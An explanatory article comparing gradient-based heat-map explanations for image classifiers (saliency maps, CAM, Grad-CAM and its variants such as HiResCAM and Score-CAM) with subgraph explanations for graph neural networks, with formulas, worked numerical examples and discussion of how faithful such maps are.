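# Grad-CAM and saliency maps for image networks compared with subgraph explanations for graph networks

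## What do the two kinds of network take in, and what do the two kinds of explanation show?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) explains the output of an image classifier. Given a picture and a class, it produces a heat map that marks the regions that raised the score of that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier. Graph networks are neural networks that take in a set of items (nodes) and the connections between them (edges), such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or papers and their citations. For these networks, the more common explanation is a subgraph, a small selection of nodes and edges that the prediction supposedly depends on.

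Image explanations such as Grad-CAM and saliency maps are partly versions of the same idea as subgraph explanations. How similar they are depends mostly on what the networks take as input.

### Pixels, filters and class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, and each layer slides small filters across its input. A filter is a block of learned weights, say 5 by 5. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. It then usually sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, a filter responds to the same pattern anywhere in the picture. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map, or channel.

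Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, often after a pooling step that shrinks each map by keeping one number per small block. Each position in a late map therefore depends on a large patch of the image, and the late maps are coarse. In VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for many of their examples, the maps of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) treat each late map as a record of where some visual pattern appears in the image.

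The network still has to turn the maps into a verdict on the whole picture. The simplest way is global average pooling, which replaces each map by its mean. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. The score of class $c$ is then

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^c_k$ is a learned weight. A large positive weight means that pattern $k$ counts in favour of class $c$. Not every network ends this way. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its feature maps, in which every output depends on every input through its own weight, and there the score is a more tangled function of the maps.

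A last step, softmax, converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one. Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax. One advantage is that the raw score for "cat" is not calculated from the other classes' scores, whereas the probability of "cat" can rise merely because those scores fall.

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM both use gradients. For each number in the input or in a layer, the gradient gives the rate at which the class score would change if that number rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them, whereas these explanation methods keep the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to the pixels or the feature maps. In the narrow sense, a saliency map is a heat map made from the pixel gradients, though many writers use the term for any map that gives a number to each position of an image. Grad-CAM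 averages the gradients over each feature map and uses that average to set how much the map contributes to the explanation.

### Atoms, bonds and messages

A graph network takes in two matrices. The feature matrix $X$ has one row describing each node. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere (some graphs use weights instead of ones). For the molecules in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, each row of $X$ holds 75 numbers describing an atom's type, hybridisation and valence, and $A$ records the bonds.

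The network computes with these by message passing. In one step it collects, for each node, the features of the neighbouring nodes, combines them with the node's own, and puts the result through a learned transformation to get new features. The best-known version comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-\frac12}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-\frac12}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

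$H^{(l)}$ holds the features of all nodes after $l$ steps, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The learned matrix $W^{(l)}$ mixes the features and is the same for every node. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix plus a connection from each node to itself, which keeps the node's own features in the sum. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the number of connections each node has, including the one to itself. The two $\tilde D$ factors scale down the features passed between well-connected nodes. $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

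The formula is easier to read one node at a time, which is how PyTorch Geometric's *torch geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*, a documentation page for a graph-learning software library, also presents it. Neighbour $j$ contributes its features to node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\hat d_i \hat d_j}$, where $\hat d$ is the connection count. Take nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group attached, that is, a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. Without the hydrogens the graph has nine atoms and nine bonds. The nitrogen has three neighbours, so its count is 4. The ring carbon beside it also has a count of 4, and each oxygen has a count of 2. Before the learned matrix and the nonlinearity, one step turns the nitrogen's features into

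$$\tfrac14 x_{\mathrm N} + \tfrac14 x_{\mathrm C} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 8}\left(x_{\mathrm O} + x_{\mathrm O'}\right)$$

and the nitrogen's row now describes an atom together with its surroundings. Each further step widens the surroundings by one bond, so $k$ layers reach $k$ edges away. In a network with three such layers, like the one Pope and colleagues trained, the nitrogen's features never reach the carbon at the far end of the ring, which is four bonds off.

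The network sums over a node's neighbours, so their order makes no difference. This is deliberate, because the numbering of atoms in a file is arbitrary. In the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) uses this to explain why an image filter can't simply slide over the adjacency matrix. Renumbering the nodes would shuffle the matrix's rows and columns, which would change the filter's output even though the graph was the same.

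Graph networks do three main jobs. The first is classifying single nodes. Kipf and Welling did this on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, where they predicted each paper's topic after training on 20 labelled papers per topic. The second is predicting links, typically by comparing the final features of two nodes to score the chance of an edge between them. The third is classifying a whole graph, such as a molecule that does or does not cross the blood-brain barrier. This requires one vector of fixed length however many atoms the molecule has, and Pope and colleagues got it by averaging the final features over all atoms. This is global average pooling again, with atoms in place of image positions, and the class score is again a weighted sum of the averages.

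What an explanation has to account for depends on the task. In Cora, the network predicts the label of one node, a paper, and only papers and links within the network's reach can have contributed to that label. For a molecule, the network makes a prediction about the entire graph.

### In what sense an image is a graph

Pope and colleagues note that one can think of images as "lattice-shaped graphs with pixel values as node feature". Each pixel is a node, edges join it to the adjacent pixels, and a convolution combines a node with its neighbours. On this view, a graph network extends the convolutional network to graphs that need not be grids.

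Graph convolution corresponds only loosely to image convolution. A 3-by-3 image filter has separate weights for the pixels on the left and right, so it can detect a vertical edge by giving those weights opposite signs. Kipf and Welling's graph layer multiplies every neighbour's features by the same matrix. On a grid of pixels, it could not distinguish the left neighbour from the right unless the pixel features included coordinates.

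The more important difference for explanations is in the edges. All pictures of a given size share the same lattice, so their adjacency matrix is constant and cannot help distinguish cats from dogs. An explanation can therefore leave out the lattice's edges without omitting anything that varies between pictures.

In molecules the edges do vary, and they carry information. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbons, one oxygen and six hydrogens, but the oxygen is at the end of the chain of heavy atoms in ethanol and between the two carbons in the ether. If $X$ listed only the chemical elements, the two molecules would have the same $X$ up to the order of the rows, and only $A$ would distinguish them. In practice, node features can also include some information about bonds, such as an atom's valence. Kipf and Welling expected their method to be especially strong where the adjacency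 matrix holds information that the node features lack, such as citation links between documents. An explanation of a graph network may therefore have to identify an edge, which a heat map with one number per node cannot do.

### A heat map and a subgraph, side by side

Selvaraju and colleagues open with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The Grad-CAM map for the class "tiger cat" highlights only the cat, and the map for "boxer", a breed of dog, highlights only the dog. Each map is a 14-by-14 grid of numbers enlarged to the size of the picture. It shows where the evidence for the class was, but, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, it is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

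Suppose a graph network trained to flag toxic molecules gives nitrobenzene a high score. A subgraph explanation might show the nitrogen, the two oxygens and the two bonds joining them in bold, with the six carbons and the other seven bonds in grey. The explanation consists of three nodes and two edges. *GNNExplainer* (2019), an early paper on explaining graph networks, starts from the fact that these networks combine node features with graph structure, and a subgraph preserves both.

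A heat map scores every part of the input, while a subgraph explanation selects a set of parts. Each score, also known as an attribution, represents a part's share in the output. The scores rank the parts but do not mark where the explanation ends, so anyone who wants a region has to pick a cutoff. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of a map's maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. A subgraph already has a boundary, usually chosen under some limit on size, and is judged as a whole, but the set alone does not rank its members.

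Two explanation methods can give different answers even when both work as intended. Suppose a network outputs "toxic" whenever a molecule has at least one nitro group. If a molecule has two, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, so a method that scores each group by deleting it would give both a zero. A method that looks for a small set sufficient for the prediction would return one of the groups and leave out the other.

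Both kinds of explanation, scores and selected parts, can be used on images and on graphs. Pope and colleagues scored atoms when they applied Grad-CAM to molecules, and thresholding an image's heat map selects a set of pixels. Comparing Grad-CAM on photographs with subgraphs on molecules therefore changes both the input and the form of the explanation, and it takes some care to tell which of them causes a difference.

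Both kinds of explanation concern a single prediction of a trained network. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, use the linear model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to distinguish this from explaining the model in general. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ explain the model, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain its output for one input. With a nonlinear network, the explanation can differ a good deal between inputs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, show heat maps for the class "ship" that highlight the wheelhouse in one picture and the sails or the bow in others. Averaged over many ship pictures, the maps highlight only the centre of the image, which helps little in explaining any one prediction.

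### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it matches what a person thinks should matter or what a dataset's labels mark as important. Both are ways for an explanation to be good, and they are easy to confuse.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier, which summarises small local patches in a single long vector (a Fisher vector) and applies a linear rule to it. The two performed fairly similarly on boats, with an average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the older classifier. Their heat maps, made by dividing the class score among the pixels, were quite different. The network's heat fell on the boat, while the older classifier's fell mostly on the water below it. The second map is an implausible account of what makes something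 a boat, but it is faithful to a classifier that relies on water. A map centred on the hull would have looked more plausible but been wrong about how that classifier works.

This assumes that the classifier relied on the water, which an odd-looking map alone does not establish. Bach and colleagues checked the maps for this type of classifier by scrambling image regions in order of their heat, and the scores fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the same type of classifier more directly, using horse photographs. It had put its heat on a source tag in the corner of the picture, which about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset carried. When they cut the tag out, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened markedly, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari,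 the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a completely faithful explanation would be a description of the entire model, which nobody could read. Every heat map and subgraph therefore gives up some accuracy about the model to stay short.

The two senses are harder to tell apart by eye in molecules than in images. Anyone can see when an explanation for the label "boat" highlights the water instead of the boat. If a network flagged nitrobenzene because of its carbon ring, a faithful subgraph would show the ring, but most viewers would not know whether the ring was the relevant part. Pope and colleagues argue that graphs need explanation methods even more than images do, partly because people without training in the field cannot pick out the relevant part of a graph by intuition. For the same reason, they cannot tell by looking when an explanation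 has picked out the wrong part.

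## How does Grad-CAM turn a class score into a heat map?

Grad-CAM combines two earlier methods, saliency maps and class activation mapping (CAM). It uses gradients, as saliency maps do, and adds up the network's last feature maps, each multiplied by a weight for the class in question, as CAM does. Saliency maps are detailed but look much the same for every class, and CAM works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure.

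### Gradients at the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier simple enough to read directly. Write a picture $I$ as one long list of pixel values, and suppose the score of class $c$ is linear, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$. The size of each weight then shows how much its pixel matters. A convolutional network is far from linear, but close to one given picture $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

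$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network gives every entry of $w$. A colour picture has three entries per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| w_{ij,\text{colour}} \right|$$

A bright point on the map is a pixel where a small change of colour would change the score a lot. The map uses absolute values, so it does not show whether the score would rise or fall. It also shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. For a linear model, the map would show the sizes of the weights, whatever the pixel values.

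The saliency maps are scattered bright points, so Simonyan and colleagues needed a separate colour-segmentation program to outline the object. They gave it the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, and the program classified the remaining pixels. They reasoned that a simple cutoff would not work because the map might mark only the most distinctive part of the object.

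A bigger problem is that pixel-level maps barely depend on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two were almost identical, so they reveal little about why the network chose a particular class. The maps are probably so similar because the gradients of all class scores pass back through the same early filters, so a strong edge anywhere in the picture affects many scores at once.

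### CAM: weighting the last feature maps

CAM starts from the other end of the network. Where a network finishes with global average pooling and one linear layer, Zhou and colleagues noticed, one can swap the order of the sums in the class score:

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M^c_{ij}}$$

The inner sum $M^c_{ij}$ is the class activation map. It has one number per position, and the average of those numbers is exactly the class score, apart from any constant that the last layer adds. Each class has its own weights $w^c_k$, so each class gets its own map. For one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

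Many widely used networks, including VGG-16, did not end this way, so they had no single weight linking a map to a class. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear layer, and trained the rebuilt networks further on 1.3 million labelled images. Their version of VGG misclassified 33.4% of validation images, against 31.2% for the original. The error of AlexNet, an older network, rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two more convolutional layers. It is also unclear how well the map explains the original network's predictions, since it comes from the rebuilt one.

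### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues kept the weighted sum but replaced the classifier's weights with gradients, which can be computed for any differentiable network. Given an image and a class $c$, the method works as follows.

The picture goes forward through the network, which produces the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the raw score $y^c$. A backward pass from $y^c$, stopping at that layer, gives the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every position of every map. Averaging over positions turns these into one weight per channel:

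$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

Bilinear interpolation enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the picture, filling in the points between known values by blending their neighbours. The values are usually rescaled first so that the highest gets the hottest colour. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in these steps.

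CAM gives a channel the same weight for "cat" in every picture, but in Grad-CAM the weight can change because the gradient describes how the later layers behave near the activations that a particular picture produces. Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a partial linearisation of the network above the feature maps. They average the gradient over positions because this worked better in their tests than taking the maximum. In a network like VGG-16, a channel's gradient can differ between positions. Averaging discards these differences, while Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM method keeps them.

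Grad-CAM can use the feature maps of any convolutional layer. The last one balances two needs: its filters respond to large patterns such as parts of objects, and its output still keeps a grid of positions. Filters in early layers respond only to local detail, and the fully connected layers that follow the last convolutional layer have no such grid. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to progressively earlier layers, the heat maps became steadily worse.

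Selvaraju et al. used a ReLU to drop negative values because they wanted only the evidence that raises the score of the chosen class. They argue that positions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less accurately. Negative weights still carry information. In a network trained to recognise scenes, they used an existing technique to name what individual channels respond to. For "book store", the channels with the highest weights responded to books and shelves, and those with the lowest responded to sky, road, water and cars, none of which appear in the heat map.

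The target $y^c$ can be an image class or any other output with a gradient, such as the probability of a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. For example, one network could answer "red", "yellow" or "yellow and red" to a question about the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" marked the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" marked its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" marked the whole hydrant.

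Rescaling the map removes its overall size, along with any indication of how high the class score was. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog that were too small for a person to notice but led VGG-16 to give "airliner" a probability of 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They reasonably present this as robustness to such tampering, but it also means that a clear map for a class is not evidence that the network gives that class a high probability.

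### A small example, and why Grad-CAM contains CAM

Take a network whose last layer has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose $A^1$ responds to pointed ears and $A^2$ to a dog's muzzle, and the network computes the score for "cat" by doubling the mean of $A^1$ and subtracting the mean of $A^2$. The means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

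Raising any one entry of $A^1$ by a small amount raises its mean by a quarter of that amount, and the score by half of it. The gradient is therefore 0.5 at all four positions, and so is the average. For $A^2$ it is $-0.25$ everywhere. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map's entries add up to 1.5, the class score. ReLU then sets the $-0.5$ to zero, leaving a single hot spot at the ears. The displayed map adds up to 2, so its sum no longer equals the score. If the negative value were kept, a colour scale running from the lowest value to the highest would show the two corners where neither feature map responded at a fifth of full heat.

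CAM would use the classifier's own weights, 2 and $-1$, and get 8 and $-2$ in place of 2 and $-0.5$. The picture is the same, four times as strong. This holds for every network with average pooling and one linear layer, as Selvaraju and colleagues prove. Differentiating the class score of such a network gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \quad\text{at every position, and hence}\quad \alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

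The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all channels and disappears when the map is rescaled. For a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is therefore the same as CAM apart from the ReLU, and without the ReLU the exact link between map and score also holds. The proof does not apply to VGG-16, so the map's entries are not guaranteed to add up to the score.

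### Finer detail, and evidence against a class

Grad-CAM can mark the cat without showing which of its features mattered. Guided Grad-CAM is meant to add this detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the pixel gradient that sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass. For "tiger cat", the product highlighted the stripes, the pointed ears and the eyes, and left the dog dark.

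Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every class, so only the coarse Grad-CAM map makes the combined image specific to a class. The stripes appear because they lie inside the region that Grad-CAM marked and because the network is sensitive to them in general. Their appearance does not show that they raised the score for "tiger cat" in particular.

Another variant reverses the sign of the gradients, so the map shows the regions that count against the class. In the example above, the weights become $-0.5$ and 0.25, and the only nonzero value after the ReLU is 0.5 at the bottom right, where the muzzle is. Removing the muzzle would raise the score from 1.5 to 2. Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations because removing the marked regions should make the network more confident in its answer.

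### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues' best-known example of using Grad-CAM concerns a flawed dataset. They trained VGG-16 further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search, but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set with a balanced mix of men and women.

The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network also mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90%.

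The heat maps suggested that the network was using gender, but heat on a face could also reflect other features, such as age or a smile. The pattern of errors, the counts, and the improvement after rebalancing confirmed that it was gender. Changing the data also confirmed what the heat map had suggested about the source tag on the horse photographs.

### Other ways to weight the channels

Many other methods build on this one. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers and gives the methods' common form as $L^c = h\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$, where $h$ is usually ReLU. Most of the methods differ in how they choose the weights $\alpha^c_k$.

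*Grad-CAM++*, by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), is a response to pictures with several objects of one class, where Grad-CAM often marks only some of them. They illustrate the cause with three feature maps of 80 positions, each responding to a different part of the object. The maps are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 where a map is active and 0 elsewhere. Averaging gives the weights 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the part with the smallest area almost disappears. Their remedy is a separate coefficient for each position, applied to positive gradients only:

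$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

They derive the coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ from second and third derivatives. To make those easy to compute they take $Y^c$ to be the exponential of the raw score. If all the layers above the maps are linear or ReLU, the coefficient works out as

$$a^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

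where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the raw score. For the three maps, the weights then stand at about 0.88 to 0.67 to 0.5, much closer together than 15 to 4 to 2, though not equal.

The illustration assumes that the gradient is zero wherever a map is inactive. In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position, active or not, so the area of a part does not affect Grad-CAM's weights. The problem that Grad-CAM++ aims to fix, at least in this form, therefore arises only in networks with more complicated final layers. Keeping only positive gradients also has a drawback, because a channel that counts against the class gets a weight of zero and can no longer cancel favourable evidence at the same position.

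Score-CAM does not use gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* that gradients can vanish where the network's response has levelled off, and that a channel with a high weight need not have a large effect on the score. In one of their pictures, three channels had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the researchers ran the network again on only the region each channel marked, the channel with the highest weight, which marked the animal's head, raised the score least.

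Score-CAM finds each channel's weight by using its feature map as a mask on the picture. It enlarges the map to the size of the picture, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the picture by it, and subtracts the class score of a blank baseline from that of the masked picture. A softmax over the channels then makes all the weights positive with a sum of one, so no channel can count against the class, as in Grad-CAM++. The method needs one forward pass per channel, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels.

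Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) instead sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the resulting drop in the score as that map's weight. In the small example, removing $A^1$ lowers the score by 2 and removing $A^2$ raises it by 0.5. Multiplying the maps by these weights gives 8 at the ears and $-1$ at the muzzle, a ratio of 8 to 1 in magnitude, compared with 4 to 1 for Grad-CAM. The drop in the score already reflects how active a map is, and multiplying by the map counts that activity a second time.

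| Method | Weight of a channel | Weights in the small example | Work per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | the classifier's own weight | 2 and −1 | one forward pass |
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 0.5 and −0.25 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | sum of positive gradients with a coefficient per position | 2.24 and 0 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Score-CAM | score of the picture masked by the channel | requires the layers below the maps | one forward pass per channel |
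| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score without the channel | 2 and −0.5 | one partial forward pass per channel |

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, ran several of these methods on the same ResNet-50. Grad-CAM took about 0.02 seconds per picture on average and Score-CAM 3.4 seconds. On ImageNet pictures, they masked each picture with its own heat map and measured how far the class score fell. The average fall was 26% for Grad-CAM, 24% for Grad-CAM++ and 20% for Score-CAM. This test somewhat favors Score-CAM because it resembles the way Score-CAM picks its weights. When they instead deleted the hottest pixels bit by bit, the score dropped somewhat faster with Grad-CAM's maps than with Score-CAM's. It is hard to call Score-CAM a clear improvement when its gain is small, depends on the test and takes about 150 times the computing time.

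### What recent work uses

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which proposes a new way of making these maps, calls Grad-CAM a standard baseline. Newer methods often keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum and change something else. Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues review, changes the target to the difference between the scores of two similar classes, such as two species of bird, so that features they share drop out. LayerCAM uses the positive gradients at each position separately, which lets it take finer detail from earlier layers. gScoreCAM was built for CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. It uses gradients to pick the most promising channels and applies Score-CAM's weighting only to those, which makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM on CLIP.

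Many current image models are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let all the patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. A convolutional feature map keeps evidence near the place it came from, but in a transformer, information from one corner of the picture can end up in the features of a patch in another. Eshghi and colleagues warn against reading the attention weights as an explanation, because a patch can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final answer. Some methods therefore pass relevance scores back through the whole network, including the attention layers.

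In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that methods that search over regions now outperform weighted sums of feature maps and get the best results on tests that insert or delete parts of the picture. These methods divide the picture into, for instance, 64 regions, hide different combinations of them, and keep the combinations that best preserve the model's answer. Gu and colleagues write that gradient methods need less computation but do not directly measure how the input regions affect the output.

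One of their own methods, TRACE, looks for a set of exactly $k$ regions. It draws many random sets of that size, runs the model on each, and shifts the next draw towards regions that appear often in the best sets. It searches for whole sets because two regions may matter only in combination, which scoring them one at a time can miss. The result is a selection of parts, as in a subgraph explanation, but the parts are image patches and TRACE doesn't use the edges between them.

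## Does a Grad-CAM map show what the image classifier used?

People often take a Grad-CAM map as evidence of what a classifier relied on. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd using 12,432 field photographs, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. They concluded from its Grad-CAM maps that its predictions depend on the diseased parts of the leaves and not on the background.

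That conclusion holds only if the highlighted regions are the ones that produced the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so whether they are depends on the network's final layers.

### One weight for a whole channel

Some networks give every position in every feature map its own weight in the class score, so the same pattern can affect the score strongly at the top of the picture and not at all at the bottom. Draelos and Carin object that Grad-CAM's averaging discards this difference, so the map can highlight places that had no effect on the score.

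Take a network with a single feature map $A$ and a final linear layer with weights $W$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 3, and all of it comes from the top left. The network multiplies the other 3, at the bottom left, by zero. The gradient of the score with respect to $A$ is just $W$, and its average is 0.25, so the Grad-CAM map is

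$$0.25\,A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After rescaling, both left-hand positions show full heat. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM skips the averaging. It multiplies gradient and activation at each position and only then adds up the channels:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, the result is $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, which is nonzero only at the position that produced the score.

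Averaging the gradients can also hide that a location lowers the score. If the two left-hand weights are changed to 2 and −1, the score is still 3 (6 − 3) and the average gradient is still 0.25. The Grad-CAM map is therefore unchanged, with full heat at the location that lowers the score. HiResCAM gives the two locations values of 6 and −3.

Draelos and Carin's proof that HiResCAM is correct for networks ending in one linear layer is short. In such a network the score is

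$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b^c$$

The gradient at each position is the weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so the HiResCAM value there is the inner sum $\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, which is the amount that position adds to the score. The whole map adds up to the score minus the constant $b^c$. CAM has the same property for a narrower class of networks.

The proof applies only to maps computed at the last convolutional layer, with a single linear layer after it. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so the gradient only describes the effect of a small change. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee for such networks. They also say they know of no gradient method that both gives reliably class-specific maps and has a guarantee for every architecture.

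The objection doesn't apply to networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. In these networks, averaging the gradients changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling to get different maps from the two methods.

The comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of objects from 20 classes. On the ResNet-34 variant, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations that the network used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The distance for HiResCAM was necessarily zero, because the proof identifies those locations with the HiResCAM map. The figures therefore measure how much the two methods differ in practice, and they show Grad-CAM's error only if the proof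 is correct.

Draelos and Carin also had 42 online workers compare 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method made each map. For dogs, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight larger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's larger 14% of the time. Most classes showed the same pattern, but potted plants strongly reversed it. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects on the ResNet-34 variant, at 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suspect that this is because Grad-CAM's highlights extend beyond what the network used, which would make its maps a less accurate account of the classifier despite their better overlap.

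Averaging can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network had detected lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps marked the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps marked the heart and body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject the network, thinking it had used the wrong part of the body.

### A network blind to the bottom of the picture

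In an ordinary network, it is hard to tell which regions of an image had no effect on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building networks in which part of the image cannot affect the output.

They began with theory, for a small untrained network that has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a pooling step and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the maps to zero and drew all other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

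$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps and $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling. $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter at $(i,j)$, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is above zero wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the image that cannot affect the score. The averaged gradient comes entirely from the upper half, but Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by it.

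The theorem concerns an average over random networks. The random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the value at any position before the final ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive. In any single random network, a given spot in the blind half may well be dark. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the analysis by citing work in which networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but this happens only under certain conditions, so they also tested a trained network.

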